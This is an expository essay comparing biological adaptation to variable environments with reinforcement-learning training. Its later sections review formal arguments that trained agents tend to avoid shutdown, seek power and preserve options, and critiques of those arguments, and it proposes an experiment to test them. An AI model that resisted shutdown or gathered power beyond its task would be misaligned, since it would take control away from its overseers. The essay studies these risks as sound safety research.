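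*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population recovers after its environment changes, with and without learning. With selection alone, recovery can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. Learning prevents this if individuals pass on what they learn, as a network does when it keeps its parameters. Recovery is faster still if each individual also tries several variants of itself and keeps the best, provided learning is effective enough.

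But if the test of those variants measures the wrong thing, trying more of them only leads to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection acts on actual growth, so in the model it can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Training has no such correction unless someone checks the results independently.

### Average reward favours the specialist

Suppose an agent has to choose which plant to sow on the plain before it knows the year's weather. Each episode lasts one year, and the reward is the growth factor of the chosen plant.

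| Policy | Average reward, 50% wet years | Average reward, 70% wet years |
|---|---|---|
| Always the wet specialist | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Either specialist, at random | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Always the generalist at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Always the generalist at 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When half the years are wet, natural selection favours the generalist, whose geometric mean is 1.2, over the wet specialist, whose geometric mean is 1.0. Training favours the specialist because its arithmetic mean is 1.25, compared with 1.2 for the generalist. Choosing between the specialists at random doesn't raise average reward when wet and dry years are equally common, and lowers it when they aren't. With 70 percent wet years, a genotype does best by producing one dry specialist for every five wet ones, but an agent that maximises average reward should never sow a dry specialist.

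The agent uses Levins' sum for fine-grained variation, although its conditions change only between episodes. The same is true of domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the objective is a policy's total reward in an episode, averaged over all the simulated environments. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that the agent's estimates of each action's value also become averages over the environments.

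If an agent can't tell which setting it is in, varied training should produce a generalist when the trade-off is weak and a specialist when it is strong. The specialist should usually be suited to the most common setting, which the designer chooses.

Some changes in environment involve hardly any trade-off. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026), a study of evolved robots, classifies environments by whether the best ways of moving conflict and whether the robot can anticipate the change. Two different stretches of rough ground may suit much the same gait. In another of the study's environments, the goal switches direction every generation, so the best ways of moving conflict for a robot without a direction sensor.

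Lo and Zhao's model gives an extreme case of the gap between average reward and growth. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that match the environment reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the logarithm of long-run growth falls short of its maximum by

p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

The shortfall is zero when f equals p. If p is 0.7, a lineage that splits evenly between the actions grows about 8 percent more slowly per generation than the best one. An agent that maximised its average reward would choose the first action every time, but a lineage that did so would go extinct the first time that action failed.

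### Compounding gains and final failures

Compounding alone doesn't make an agent maximise the geometric mean. If an episode lasts ten years and the reward is the final number of plants, the wet specialist still has the higher average, 931 against 619 for the generalist. The generalist does better only if the agent maximises the average *logarithm* of the final number, which gives less weight to a few very lucky decades.

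Even then, picking a specialist at random each year wouldn't help. An agent that sows the whole plain with one type has a geometric mean of 1.0 however it picks. To reach 1.25 it has to sow half the plain with each type in the same year, so the available actions have to include dividing its stock.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with a betting game. The agent starts with 100 units of wealth and bets a share α of its current wealth on each toss of a fair coin. It gains 50 percent of the bet on heads and loses 40 percent on tails. The logarithm of its long-run growth factor is

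½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α)

which is highest when α is 0.25.

| Share of wealth bet | Average growth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% |

An agent that maximises its expected wealth bets everything and almost certainly ends up with close to nothing. Baumann and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method. These agents lost less, but still ended with less than they started with. Some algorithms maximise the average reward over an endless run instead of a fixed one, but they have the same problem because they still average over all the ways the coin could fall.

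Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies:

- **Transforming the returns:** the algorithm learns a transformation from data and trains the agent on changes in the transformed returns. In a game of compounding bets, a logarithm does this job.
- **Rewarding growth directly:** *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective, with a setting that controls how much each counts.
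- **Repeating the choice:** the agent faces the same decision many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the consequences of compounding.

All three improved the agents' results in coin-toss games, but researchers have so far tried them only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

An agent can learn to avoid fatal risks without any of these changes. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

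This is a problem if the designer looks at the average per trip. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards of a whole episode, and a destroyed robot earns nothing on its remaining trips. With these numbers, the safe route has the higher expected total if an episode lasts at least 23 trips. The direct route is better in shorter episodes, and in episodes of any length if the algorithm discounts future rewards by more than about 8 percent per trip. Episode length and the discount can therefore make an agent cautious or reckless even if the rewards stay the same.

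### When the agent can observe the setting

If the agent can see what kind of year is coming, it should sow the specialist that suits it, for a reward of 2.0 every year. Following an imperfect cue still earns more on average than always sowing the same specialist, as long as the cue is better than chance. It also earns more than the generalist's 1.4 if the cue is right over 60 percent of the time. Natural selection would favor a genotype that follows a weak shared cue with only some of its seeds, but an agent trained on average reward should follow it every time.

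Researchers have studied for decades when it pays to learn during a lifetime. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, simulated agents that predict the value of food from its ingredients. The value of each ingredient switches at random between two environments. After each meal, the agent adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses to value the ingredients. For the prediction task, a simulated process of mutation and selection arrived at roughly this rule:

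change in weights = learning rate × ingredients × (actual value − predicted value)

Each agent starts life with weights halfway between the two environments. If its learning rate is zero, the weights never change, and the agent is like a broadly tolerant organism that ignores cues. Higher learning rates evolved when the environments were further apart, and lower ones evolved when the food values contained more random noise. When the environments were similar and the noise was strong, the rate fell to about zero.

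The learning rate also varied with how often the environment switched, rising from a low value as switches became more frequent, then falling to zero. Slow learning was enough when switches were rare, and when they were very frequent, the agent did better by staying in the middle. This matches the biological prediction that plasticity loses its value when conditions change faster than an organism can respond.

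When Giannakakis and colleagues gave the agents bodies and made them search for food, the learning rate again rose with the distance between environments and fell with frequent switching. The initial rise didn't appear, perhaps because these agents came across too little food in a lifetime. The researchers wrote that firm conclusions would need more data.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, later tested similar predictions on small versions of the networks behind large language models. Such a network can store the answer to a task in its parameters during training, or it can work the answer out from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Ku and colleagues compare the first to genetic evolution and the second to plasticity.

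In one task, the network received ten points on a wave and had to predict another. In a second, it received two labeled handwritten characters and had to label a new image of one of them. The researchers varied how fast the correct answers changed during training and how reliable the examples were. They then gave the network prompts that contradicted what it would have stored during training, to see which it used.

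In most cases, the results matched the biology. Networks relied on the prompt when the answers kept changing and the examples were reliable, and on their parameters when the answers were stable. The one exception was in the character task, where networks with perfectly reliable examples kept using the prompt even when the answers never changed.

Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take almost no resources to maintain, or that memorising labels for 1,623 characters was too hard. To test how difficulty affects which method the networks use, they cut the number of characters to 100, with nearly stable answers and mostly reliable examples. The networks then relied on stored answers first and switched to the prompt later, whereas with all 1,623 characters they favoured the prompt from the start. The difficulty of learning each method clearly matters, but the experiment didn't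 measure the resources needed to maintain either.

An agent can also work out its setting from how the world responds to its actions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) describes a single policy for driving 100 racing vehicles it never trained on. The policy combines randomised training with a component that adapts to the current vehicle while driving, so its breadth comes partly from plasticity.

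### Training over randomised environments

In robotics, engineers use domain randomisation because no simulator matches a real machine exactly. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones whose simulated thrust, drag and inertia varied by up to 10 percent, with control delays of up to 40 milliseconds. This variation was meant to stop the policy from memorising a sequence of commands and make it respond to what the drone was doing. The trained policy then flew real drones without further training.

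*GzDRL* (2026) directly compares two policies for a simulated drone that balances a pole. One trained with fixed physics, and the other trained with mass, inertia and motor response that varied by up to 10 percent. In 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with varied physics scored 643 on average, and the one trained with fixed physics scored 440. Scores differed widely between episodes, with spreads of 232 and 176 respectively.

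During training, the policy with varied physics scored slightly lower than the one with fixed physics, 398 against 428. This is weak evidence that breadth reduced performance, because each policy was scored under its own training conditions. A better test would run both policies with the original fixed physics.

The results in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) show no sign that giving up breadth made the robot faster. A policy trained and tested in simulation without randomisation was slightly slower than those trained with it, and stayed upright about as often. This comparison used a single random seed, so the difference in speed may be chance. On the real robot, policies trained without randomisation fell over at once.

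More randomisation isn't always better. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely varying physics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, and so move too cautiously on the actual robot. Unrealistic combinations of settings can also teach it to ignore differences that matter. The work recommends measuring the robot accurately first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

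This caution resembles conservative bet-hedging, except that a bet-hedger accepts lower average fitness in exchange for less variation. If training has worked properly, the cautious policy has the highest average return over the randomised settings, and its caution reduces performance only on the particular robot the engineers care about. They could make the policy less cautious by narrowing the range of settings, without changing the objective.

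Randomisation also prepares a policy mainly for conditions within or near its training range. The successes with real machines show that this range included something close enough to reality, much as yeast that lived in both clean and salty media could adapt to both. These successes don't show that the policy could handle an entirely different kind of change.

### Tasks that come one after another

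Randomised training mixes the settings, so the policy practises all of them throughout. When tasks come one after another, a network often forgets earlier ones because training on a new task overwrites parameters that the old ones needed. It may also lose some of its ability to learn, and so perform worse on a new task than a network trained from scratch. Machine-learning researchers call this "loss of plasticity", using "plasticity" to mean the ability to keep learning rather than a response to cues.

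Populations may keep broad tolerance even in a stable environment. In *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022) simulated evolving populations without neural networks. Each individual had a tolerance curve of fixed area, as in Lynch and Gabriel's model, and its optimum, breadth and mutation rate could evolve. When the environment was stable and had only one niche, the breadth shrank almost to nothing. With many slightly different niches, broad tolerance could persist even though conditions never changed.

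Breadth persisted mainly where niches supported few individuals, because a broad individual could reproduce in every niche it survived in. Breadth stayed very low when all individuals competed in a single pool, probably because there was no limited room in each niche to cap what an individual could gain by excelling in one place. An ordinary average reward also has no such cap, so a very high score in one setting can make up for poor scores elsewhere.

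In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks, the largest with more than a million parameters, instead of these simple simulated individuals. They compared PPO and several of its variants with two methods based on random changes. A genetic algorithm keeps many networks, makes altered copies and retains the best. An evolution strategy keeps one central network, tests many altered copies, and moves the central network towards the changes that scored well.

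Each method faced either twenty different tasks in a row or two tasks that alternated ten times. Changes between tasks included different physics, shifted sensor readings and reversed controls. Each method's score was how well it learned the tasks minus how much it later forgot.

| Method | Learning new tasks | Keeping old ones |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Lost the ability to learn | Little to keep from later tasks |
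| PPO variants for changing tasks | Partly restored | Forgot more |
| Genetic algorithm | Best | Forgot more than the evolution strategy |
| Evolution strategy | Good | Best overall balance |

The evolution strategy clearly beat every gradient-trained method in eight of 18 settings, and no gradient-trained method clearly won in any. The evolution strategy did less well on a simulated running robot. In two tasks with reversed controls, it learned only one version of the controls.

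Nisioti and colleagues think the evolution strategy does well because it looks for parameters that still work after small random changes. The range of parameters that solve one task is then wide, so it overlaps more often with the range that solves the next. Methods with larger overlaps balanced learning and forgetting better. They also saw networks move towards solutions shared by two alternating tasks, as in Wang and Dai's simulations of switching environments.

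The comparison may understate what genetic algorithms can do. To compare single agents, Nisioti and colleagues tested a network with the average of each population's parameters, but averaging very different networks can produce one that performs much worse than the best of them. They adjusted the algorithm to reduce this problem. A population of specialists can also be useful even when no single network can combine their abilities.

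### An agent that stores specialists

Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) built an agent of this kind in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*. It evolves small networks, saves copies of successful ones, and records which physical conditions each copy worked in. Later, it chooses a copy by comparing the current physical conditions with those it has met before and by tracking how well its choices perform.

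The agent had to balance a pole on a cart under three combinations of gravity and pole in turn, without being told when they changed. The researchers then froze the networks and tested the agent on the three old settings and two new ones. It could still learn during the test which of its stored networks worked best. The table shows how often each version of the agent succeeded over 30 repetitions of the experiment, and how much practice it had.

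| Version of the agent | Successful test episodes | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added features | 38.5% | 0.27 million |
| Archive of specialists only | 24.7% | 0.27 million |
| Extra search after failures | 63.3% | 4.5 million |
| Extra search and archive | 58.9% | 4.9 million |
| Extra search, archive and detection of changes | 83.2% | 4.9 million |

The increase from 38.5 to 83.2 percent is partly due to more training, because the full agent took about 18 times as many training steps. The version at 63.3 percent is a fairer comparison, since it was trained nearly as much.

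An archive of specialists didn't help when the agent couldn't identify which conditions each one suited. Detecting changes fixed this problem, but it also let the agent store about 16 specialists on average instead of five, so part of the gain may come from the larger archive. The method of choosing a specialist also mattered, since the full agent's success rate fell to 53.8 percent when it always used the one with the highest stored rating.

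This agent's breadth was also limited. It kept the pole up for an average of 490 of 500 steps in a new setting close to Earth's gravity, but 367 under about five times Earth's gravity. It also learned pole balancing more slowly than PPO and scored lower than soft actor-critic, another standard method, on a simulated running robot. Vicco Zarate and Vicco don't claim that it beats other methods designed for changing tasks.

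This agent is a generalist in the same sense as a plant genotype that produces specialists for both wet and dry conditions. The plant loses part of its seed every year because some of it is in the wrong form. The agent's unused specialists take up only a little memory, so it loses almost nothing by keeping one for conditions that may never return.

### What breadth costs a network

A single network that handles many settings might perform worse in each than stored specialists, which don't share parameters. The closest comparison comes from *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), in which one drone navigation policy for many camera layouts had a success rate only 2 percent lower than specialists each trained on a single layout.

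In Lynch and Gabriel's model, the area under the tolerance curve is fixed, so doubling the breadth of tolerance halves the peak. That is a much larger loss than the one found in navigation. But the navigation method converts readings from different layouts into a common form, which may remove much of the conflict between layouts before the policy has to act. The small loss therefore doesn't show that a policy could gain breadth with little loss of performance on tasks that demand opposite actions.

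Designers can also make a generalist larger. In a robot-arm experiment in *Multi-Objective Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), each specialist network has about 85 million parameters, and the generalist, which handles four versions of a task, has about 293 million. The generalist is smaller than four specialists combined (about 340 million). But it is more than three times the size of the one specialist that a given version needs, and a larger network generally needs more computation for every decision. The researchers chose these sizes, so the figures don't show how large the generalist had to be.

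A generalist also divides its training time among many tasks, so it gets less practice at each. This resembles the diluted selection that slows biological generalists. Designers can compensate by training longer or by training specialists first. In *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026), researchers trained specialist policies for walking robots across 355 indoor scenes, then trained one generalist to imitate them. Evolution, by contrast, can combine useful mutations from different individuals only through recombination.

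An organism divides limited energy and tissue among its abilities, while a designer can often give a network more parameters, data and computation. A large network is therefore less likely than an organism to be a poor generalist. If the extra resources make the trade-off between abilities weak enough, even training on average reward favours breadth. But more parameters can't remove a conflict that comes from missing information, such as when an agent must choose which plant to sow without being able to foresee the year's weather.

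None of these experiments compares a large language model with a copy fine-tuned (trained further) for a single task. A fair comparison would include model size, training data and the amount of computation as well as performance, because a generalist that has to be three times as large to match a specialist still needs extra resources for its breadth.

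## Whether broad abilities bring option-preserving behaviour

Breadth is how well an agent does across different conditions. Option-preserving behaviour keeps many future outcomes reachable, such as by avoiding irreversible steps or holding reserves. Training in changing settings might produce one without the other. For example, a drone policy that flies well with many camera layouts may still drain its battery on the first target it finds. The difference matters for AI safety because an agent that resists being switched off, or gathers resources it doesn't yet need, is also keeping its options open.

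### Breadth and reserves in organisms

A weed that grows tolerably in both wet and dry years may germinate all its seeds at once, while a desert annual that thrives only in wet years may keep much of its seed dormant. In Cohen's model of seed dormancy, a plant that tolerates bad years better needs a smaller reserve of dormant seeds. In the earlier example, the best share of dormant seeds falls from about 43 percent to 23 percent if each seedling leaves 0.2 seeds in a bad year instead of none.

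Animals can also have both broad abilities and reserves. Some large-brained birds are flexible and also hide food in autumn, which helps them survive variable winters.

Selection has often favoured irreversible commitment too. Pacific salmon spend their reserves on a single spawning and then die. A barnacle larva explores several surfaces before it cements itself to one for life. The salmon gives up all its own options, but it passes its genes on in thousands of eggs. A seed bank also keeps options open for a genotype rather than for individual seeds, most of which may die in the soil.

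### What waiting is worth

The barnacle larva inspects the rock before committing, which takes time and energy. The wet and dry plain shows when such a delay pays. Suppose that an agent has to choose one specialist to sow, that wet and dry years are equally common, and that it can't resow. If it commits now, it earns 1.25 on average. Alternatively, it can pay k to observe one year first and then sow for the next. If the observed weather persists with probability a, it works like a cue with accuracy a, so the agent earns on average

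0.5 + 1.5a − k

This is more than 1.25 only if k is below 1.5a − 0.75. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent can also sow a generalist that earns 1.4 in any year.

| Chance that the weather persists | Highest worthwhile k, specialists only | Highest worthwhile k, generalist available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
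| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If each year's weather is independent of the last, observing a year is worth nothing, however large the changes are. Change without persistence therefore removes the value of waiting. (Strictly, what matters is whether the agent can predict the weather. If wet and dry years usually alternate, a is below 0.5, and the agent can gain by sowing the opposite of what it saw.)

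The generalist option makes waiting less valuable at every level of persistence above 0.5. An agent with a choice that works well in any weather gains less from finding out what the weather will be, just as a tolerant plant gains less from keeping a seed bank.

Waiting also has value only because the agent can't undo its choice. If it could replace the crop without loss once the weather became clear, it might as well sow at once. Whether to wait depends too on what the agent loses by waiting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that free information never makes an agent's choices worse, because the agent could always ignore it. But a farmer who waits a year to learn about the weather may lose a harvest.

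### Counting reward functions

The best-known formal argument that capable agents will keep their options open isn't about changing environments at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a fixed rule for the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They define the power of a state s as

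POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the highest expected total reward the agent could collect from that state on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

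If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With ten places to choose from, the power is about 0.91.

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Such an agent ends up in some lasting pattern, such as staying in one state or cycling between several. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set with the states renamed, then under some further conditions optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. "Tend to" means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles lead optimal agents to the larger set as to the smaller one.

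For example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two spots. The rewards for these three end states are 3, 1 and 0, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, or two-thirds, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, although nobody built in a preference for survival.

Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. A related result suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will usually avoid breaking it right away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Designers would welcome that kind of option-preserving behaviour.

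The theorem varies the reward function and keeps the environment's rules fixed, whereas training in changing settings usually varies the rules and keeps the reward function fixed. The model can include changing weather, but only if the weather is part of the state, the agent can observe it, and it changes with fixed probabilities. The theorem doesn't compare agents from stable and variable environments. An agent that is optimal in one fixed environment may be useless in any other, so if the argument works, it applies to extreme specialists as much as to generalists.

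Real agents are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, provided the decision-maker is retargetable. This roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it toward other outcomes.

### From possible goals to trained agents

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, because training doesn't pick at random from all possible goals. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

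Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can't return to any state it visited in training, so its training doesn't limit how it values the states it can now reach. A goal that fits the training and favours shutdown must value the shutdown state more than any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the values of the shutdown state and one of those other states gives a goal that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on. If there are n states that the agent could revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This is at least half of the goals with one such state, and at least 90 percent with nine.

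The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that no state has a negative reward, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future. The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. For example, if every step brought a loss, shutting down would be a good way to stop the losses.

Varied training could make the result apply less often. If the designers had placed the coin at random, "reach the end" would no longer have fitted the agent's behaviour, and fewer situations would have been new to it. But in a situation that was still entirely new, n would depend on the states available there and not on how varied the training had been, so the calculated share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown would be as high as before.

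The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the weakest, because a training method may favour some compatible goals over others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't necessarily optimise reward. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

### What such results predict

Tarsney avoids some of these assumptions by asking what an agent with unknown goals would do if it maximised its expected utility, the average value it assigns to the possible outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about all the same probability distributions over outcomes and some additional ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the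 agent is almost certain to prefer it.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at one-sixth each.

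| Agent's values | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that wants to avoid one disastrous outcome needs a different kind of power from one that wants to achieve one very good outcome. Without knowing which agent we have, we can't say which choice is more likely. Tarsney thinks the results predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. They would predict much less in a world where many powerful agents limit what each other can do.

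Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if AI systems do tend to preserve options, this wouldn't show that they will try to disempower humanity. In his Dreamland example, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can move between these states but can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most reward functions would favour going in. If so, designers have an easy substitute for an off switch. If a clever agent would see that being anywhere in Dreamland is much like being shut down, then counting states is a poor way to predict its choice.

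This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't rule out every reason for avoiding shutdown. An agent that wants to finish a particular task would have a reason to avoid both the off state and Dreamland.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling goals is little help in working out which goals an agent is likely to have. It isn't just luck that someone who helps an old woman across the street doesn't prefer to rob her, even though swapping the values they place on helping and robbing gives a possible set of preferences. Adding more possible crimes doesn't make that person more likely to commit one, either. The objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice of goals.

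His case that capable systems would learn better goals is less convincing. Part of his evidence is that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give every human a tumour to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task.

An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without taking options from anyone else. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each has complete power over the toppings without taking any power from the others. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it.

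### Adapting to the world or controlling it

Even if changing settings make an agent adaptable, its adaptability can conflict with its influence over the world, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its later actions, which is close to the biological sense of responding to cues. Its empowerment is the influence of its actions on its later observations. They measure both in units of information, such as bits.

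Their theorem concerns the two quantities over the same stretch of time:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

The limit m depends on the length of the stretch and the number of possible observations and actions. With two of each, it is about one bit per step. An agent that reaches the limit on one quantity has none of the other.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The lever's effect increases steadily from room to room until, in the rightmost room, it controls the light completely. The mouse keeps receiving new information on the left but has no control there, while on the right it has full control but learns nothing, because the light only reflects its own actions. A mouse that stays on the right will therefore never find out if the coin's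 bias drifts over time.

Plasticity and empowerment don't always conflict. The theorem sets an upper limit, so an agent well below it can gain both. An agent can also learn in one period and exert control in another, as the mouse could by walking along the corridor. Plasticity also doesn't guarantee breadth, since an agent may respond strongly to everything it observes and still respond badly.

Empowerment also differs from power as Turner and colleagues define it, because it measures how much an agent can affect what it observes, whether or not those effects are valuable. Even so, the theorem is a reason not to treat adaptability and control as one general capacity. Control can also replace adaptability; for example, people who heat their houses need less tolerance of cold.

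### What biology adds

The power-seeking theorems count possible goals in a fixed environment. Biology offers cases in which the environment changed and selection determined which behaviour lasted. In those cases, organisms don't keep options open just because they might be useful. In Cohen's model, for example, dormancy disappears when bad years are mild enough. Selection can also favour breeding once and then dying, as Pacific salmon do, even if most possible goals would favour survival.

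The biology also gives a reason to expect that broad agents will sometimes keep fewer options open. Broad tolerance and stored reserves can protect against the same danger, so an organism with plenty of one has less use for the other. This would not hold where breadth makes the options more useful, as it might for an agent whose many skills let it use almost any resource it kept.

Seeds don't plan, however; selection gives them a dormancy rate that worked in the past. An agent that can plan might work out the value of an option it never encountered in training. The biological record is therefore better evidence about the habits training instils than about the strategies a capable agent reaches by reasoning.

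### An experiment that could separate the two

Agents already learn to control useful objects without any direct reward for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes simulated agents that learned to lock movable blocks in place as barriers while playing hide-and-seek, and presents this as an example of keeping options open. The example doesn't show that varied experience creates a general preference for options. The blocks helped the agents win the game they were trained on, and locking a block in place is closer to committing it to one use than to keeping it available for others.

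A better test would separately vary the range of layouts agents train on and the persistence of the weather. Agents could learn to farm a simulated plain, some on a single layout of fields and obstacles and others on thousands. Within each group, some agents would face weather that was independent from year to year, and others would face weather that persisted with probability 0.9. Wet and dry specialist crops would always earn 2.0 in matching weather and 0.5 otherwise, and there would be no generalist crop. The penalty for observing a year before sowing would vary at random, so that every agent experienced both small and large penalties.

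The researchers would measure breadth on unfamiliar layouts where agents had to sow immediately. They would measure option-keeping on a familiar layout by penalising waiting more and more heavily until the agent stopped doing it.

| Layouts in training | Chance that the weather persists | Highest price paid if agents learn what waiting is worth | Highest price paid if breadth itself brings option-keeping |
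|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0.5 | 0 | above 0 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Thousands | 0.9 | 0.60 | above 0.60 |

The second row is the most informative because those agents should be broad, but nothing in their training makes waiting worthwhile. All groups would need the same amount of training, networks of the same size and many random seeds, because a poorly trained agent might also give up too much to keep its options open.

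An agent could learn how much reward to give up in order to wait without having any wider tendency to keep options open. A further test should therefore include a choice that never came up in training, such as whether to walk through a gate that locks behind it when the rewards on both sides are equal. In one version, staying outside the gate would leave the agent many places to go, all of them alike. An agent that still preferred to stay outside would be responding to the number of options rather than their usefulness, which is what Thorstad's Dreamland example calls into question. Adding a second agent would show whether the first one only kept its own options open or also blocked the other's.

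It is unclear whether anyone has run an experiment like this, though some of the tools exist. *The Veto Variable* mentions POWERplay, software that Harris released in 2022 to measure power in reinforcement-learning settings, including multi-agent ones. Abel and colleagues still list efficient estimation of plasticity and empowerment as future work, along with experiments on how the two vary with an agent's design and environment.
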